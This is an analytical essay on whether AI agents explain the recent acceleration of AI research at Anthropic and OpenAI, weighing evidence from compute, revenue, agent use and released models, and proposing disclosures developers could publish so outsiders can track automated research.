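Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for testing their ideas, which it had a strong incentive to do if AI made them more productive. Using Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That may not rebut Tadepalli's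 argument, because a developer can increase computing for experiments faster than computing for training.

Part of this dispute is about whether to credit the chips or the agents. If Anthropic bought chips because agents had made them more useful, AI was also a cause of the purchase. The distinction still matters to an outsider, who has some chance of seeing the chips and almost none of seeing the agents.

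In a rival explanation, AI labor plays a much smaller role. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same advance was responsible. If so, Anthropic should settle into a new steady pace, whereas if agents are responsible, its research should keep accelerating as agents improve. A single year of data is not enough to tell which is right. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is consistent with both contributing.

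### What chips and spending would have shown

Growth in computing suggests faster research only if it exceeds the growth that sustained the earlier pace. An outsider with good satellite images and Anthropic's accounts could have worked out that the company's computing roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If they assumed that research speed is proportional to computing, they would have reached METR's result, that Anthropic was moving twice as fast. But computing had also grown quickly during the period METR used for comparison. OpenAI's, for example, roughly quadrupled in 2025.

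Revenue could have misled in a similar way, by making growth appear to accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

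At OpenAI, the main change was in how researchers used their computing. OpenAI found that median use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, the department's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by October this figure was $2,400, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. A count of buildings or chips could not have shown this change, or that agents were three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code.

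OpenAI's September report also shows how a company can reallocate computing power while total use stays nearly the same. In August the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, it cut the chips given to Astra-class models in one kind of training by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. An observer measuring the data center's power use would probably not have noticed the shift.

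Inputs still deserve weight. A developer can't run an experiment that needs more chips than it has, so research compute limits how many large experiments it can do. That limit may become tighter, since OpenAI expects computing to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. Growth in computing has also tracked growth in capability for years, and Whitfill and Wu found that companies' growing training runs explained much of the variation in their data. When Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to jump ahead of the capability trend in spring 2026, Todd considered whether an unusually large training run was the reason. This was a sensible possibility to check, although one outside guess put the run at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly on the long-term trend for training compute.

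Computing is probably the best input an outsider can observe for forecasting the usual pace of progress. It works less well when the relationship between computing and progress changes, as METR believes happened at Anthropic. Close observers also missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 percent.

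### Released models as a trace

Publicly available models are the closest equivalent to a captured tank. Anyone can test them, and their performance reflects everything the developer did, regardless of how many chips and staff it had. The developer has achieved at least what these models can do.

But the developer chooses which models to release and when. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in Anthropic's pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Nostalgebraist, however, sees the change of pace in the public scores alone. The released models were therefore useful evidence of a change, though weaker than the internal ones.

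A constant delay before release would do little harm, because outsiders would see the true pace a few months late, but a changing delay distorts the pace they see. Suppose a developer finishes two models six months apart, then releases the first after a three-month delay and the second after a nine-month delay. The releases are twelve months apart, so the developer's research appears to move at half its true speed. If the delay shrinks, research appears faster than it is. An outsider who knows when the developer finished each model can correct for this.

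Even a perfect record of capability would not show how much progress came from research, because a better model may come from better ideas or simply from a larger training run. A released model is therefore most useful for estimating research speed when the developer also states how much computing went into it.

### Disclosures that would fill the gaps

OpenAI says that the law should require AI developers to track their progress toward automated research publicly. The most useful disclosures would supply the numbers that outsiders now have to guess:

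| What outsiders have to guess | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|
| K, research compute | Chip-hours each quarter for experiments, final training runs, internal agents and customers |
| Large experiments | How many it ran, and their size relative to its largest training run |
| L, research labor | Number of researchers, hours of agent work, and how often agents succeed without help |
| AI's contribution | Results of trials that randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without agents |
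| Unreleased progress | Benchmark scores for internal models, with the date it finished each one |
| Contribution of training compute | Operations used to train each model |

The trials would be the hardest to arrange, since researchers may refuse to work without agents, but they would test AI's contribution without relying on anyone's impressions. They would still leave out projects that staff attempt only because agents reduce the work involved.

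Some of these numbers could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. Publishing them as ratios, or after a delay of several months, would reduce that problem. A developer could say that its computing for experiments grew 2.5 times in a year without describing any experiments, and outsiders could use that figure to test Tadepalli's explanation against METR's.
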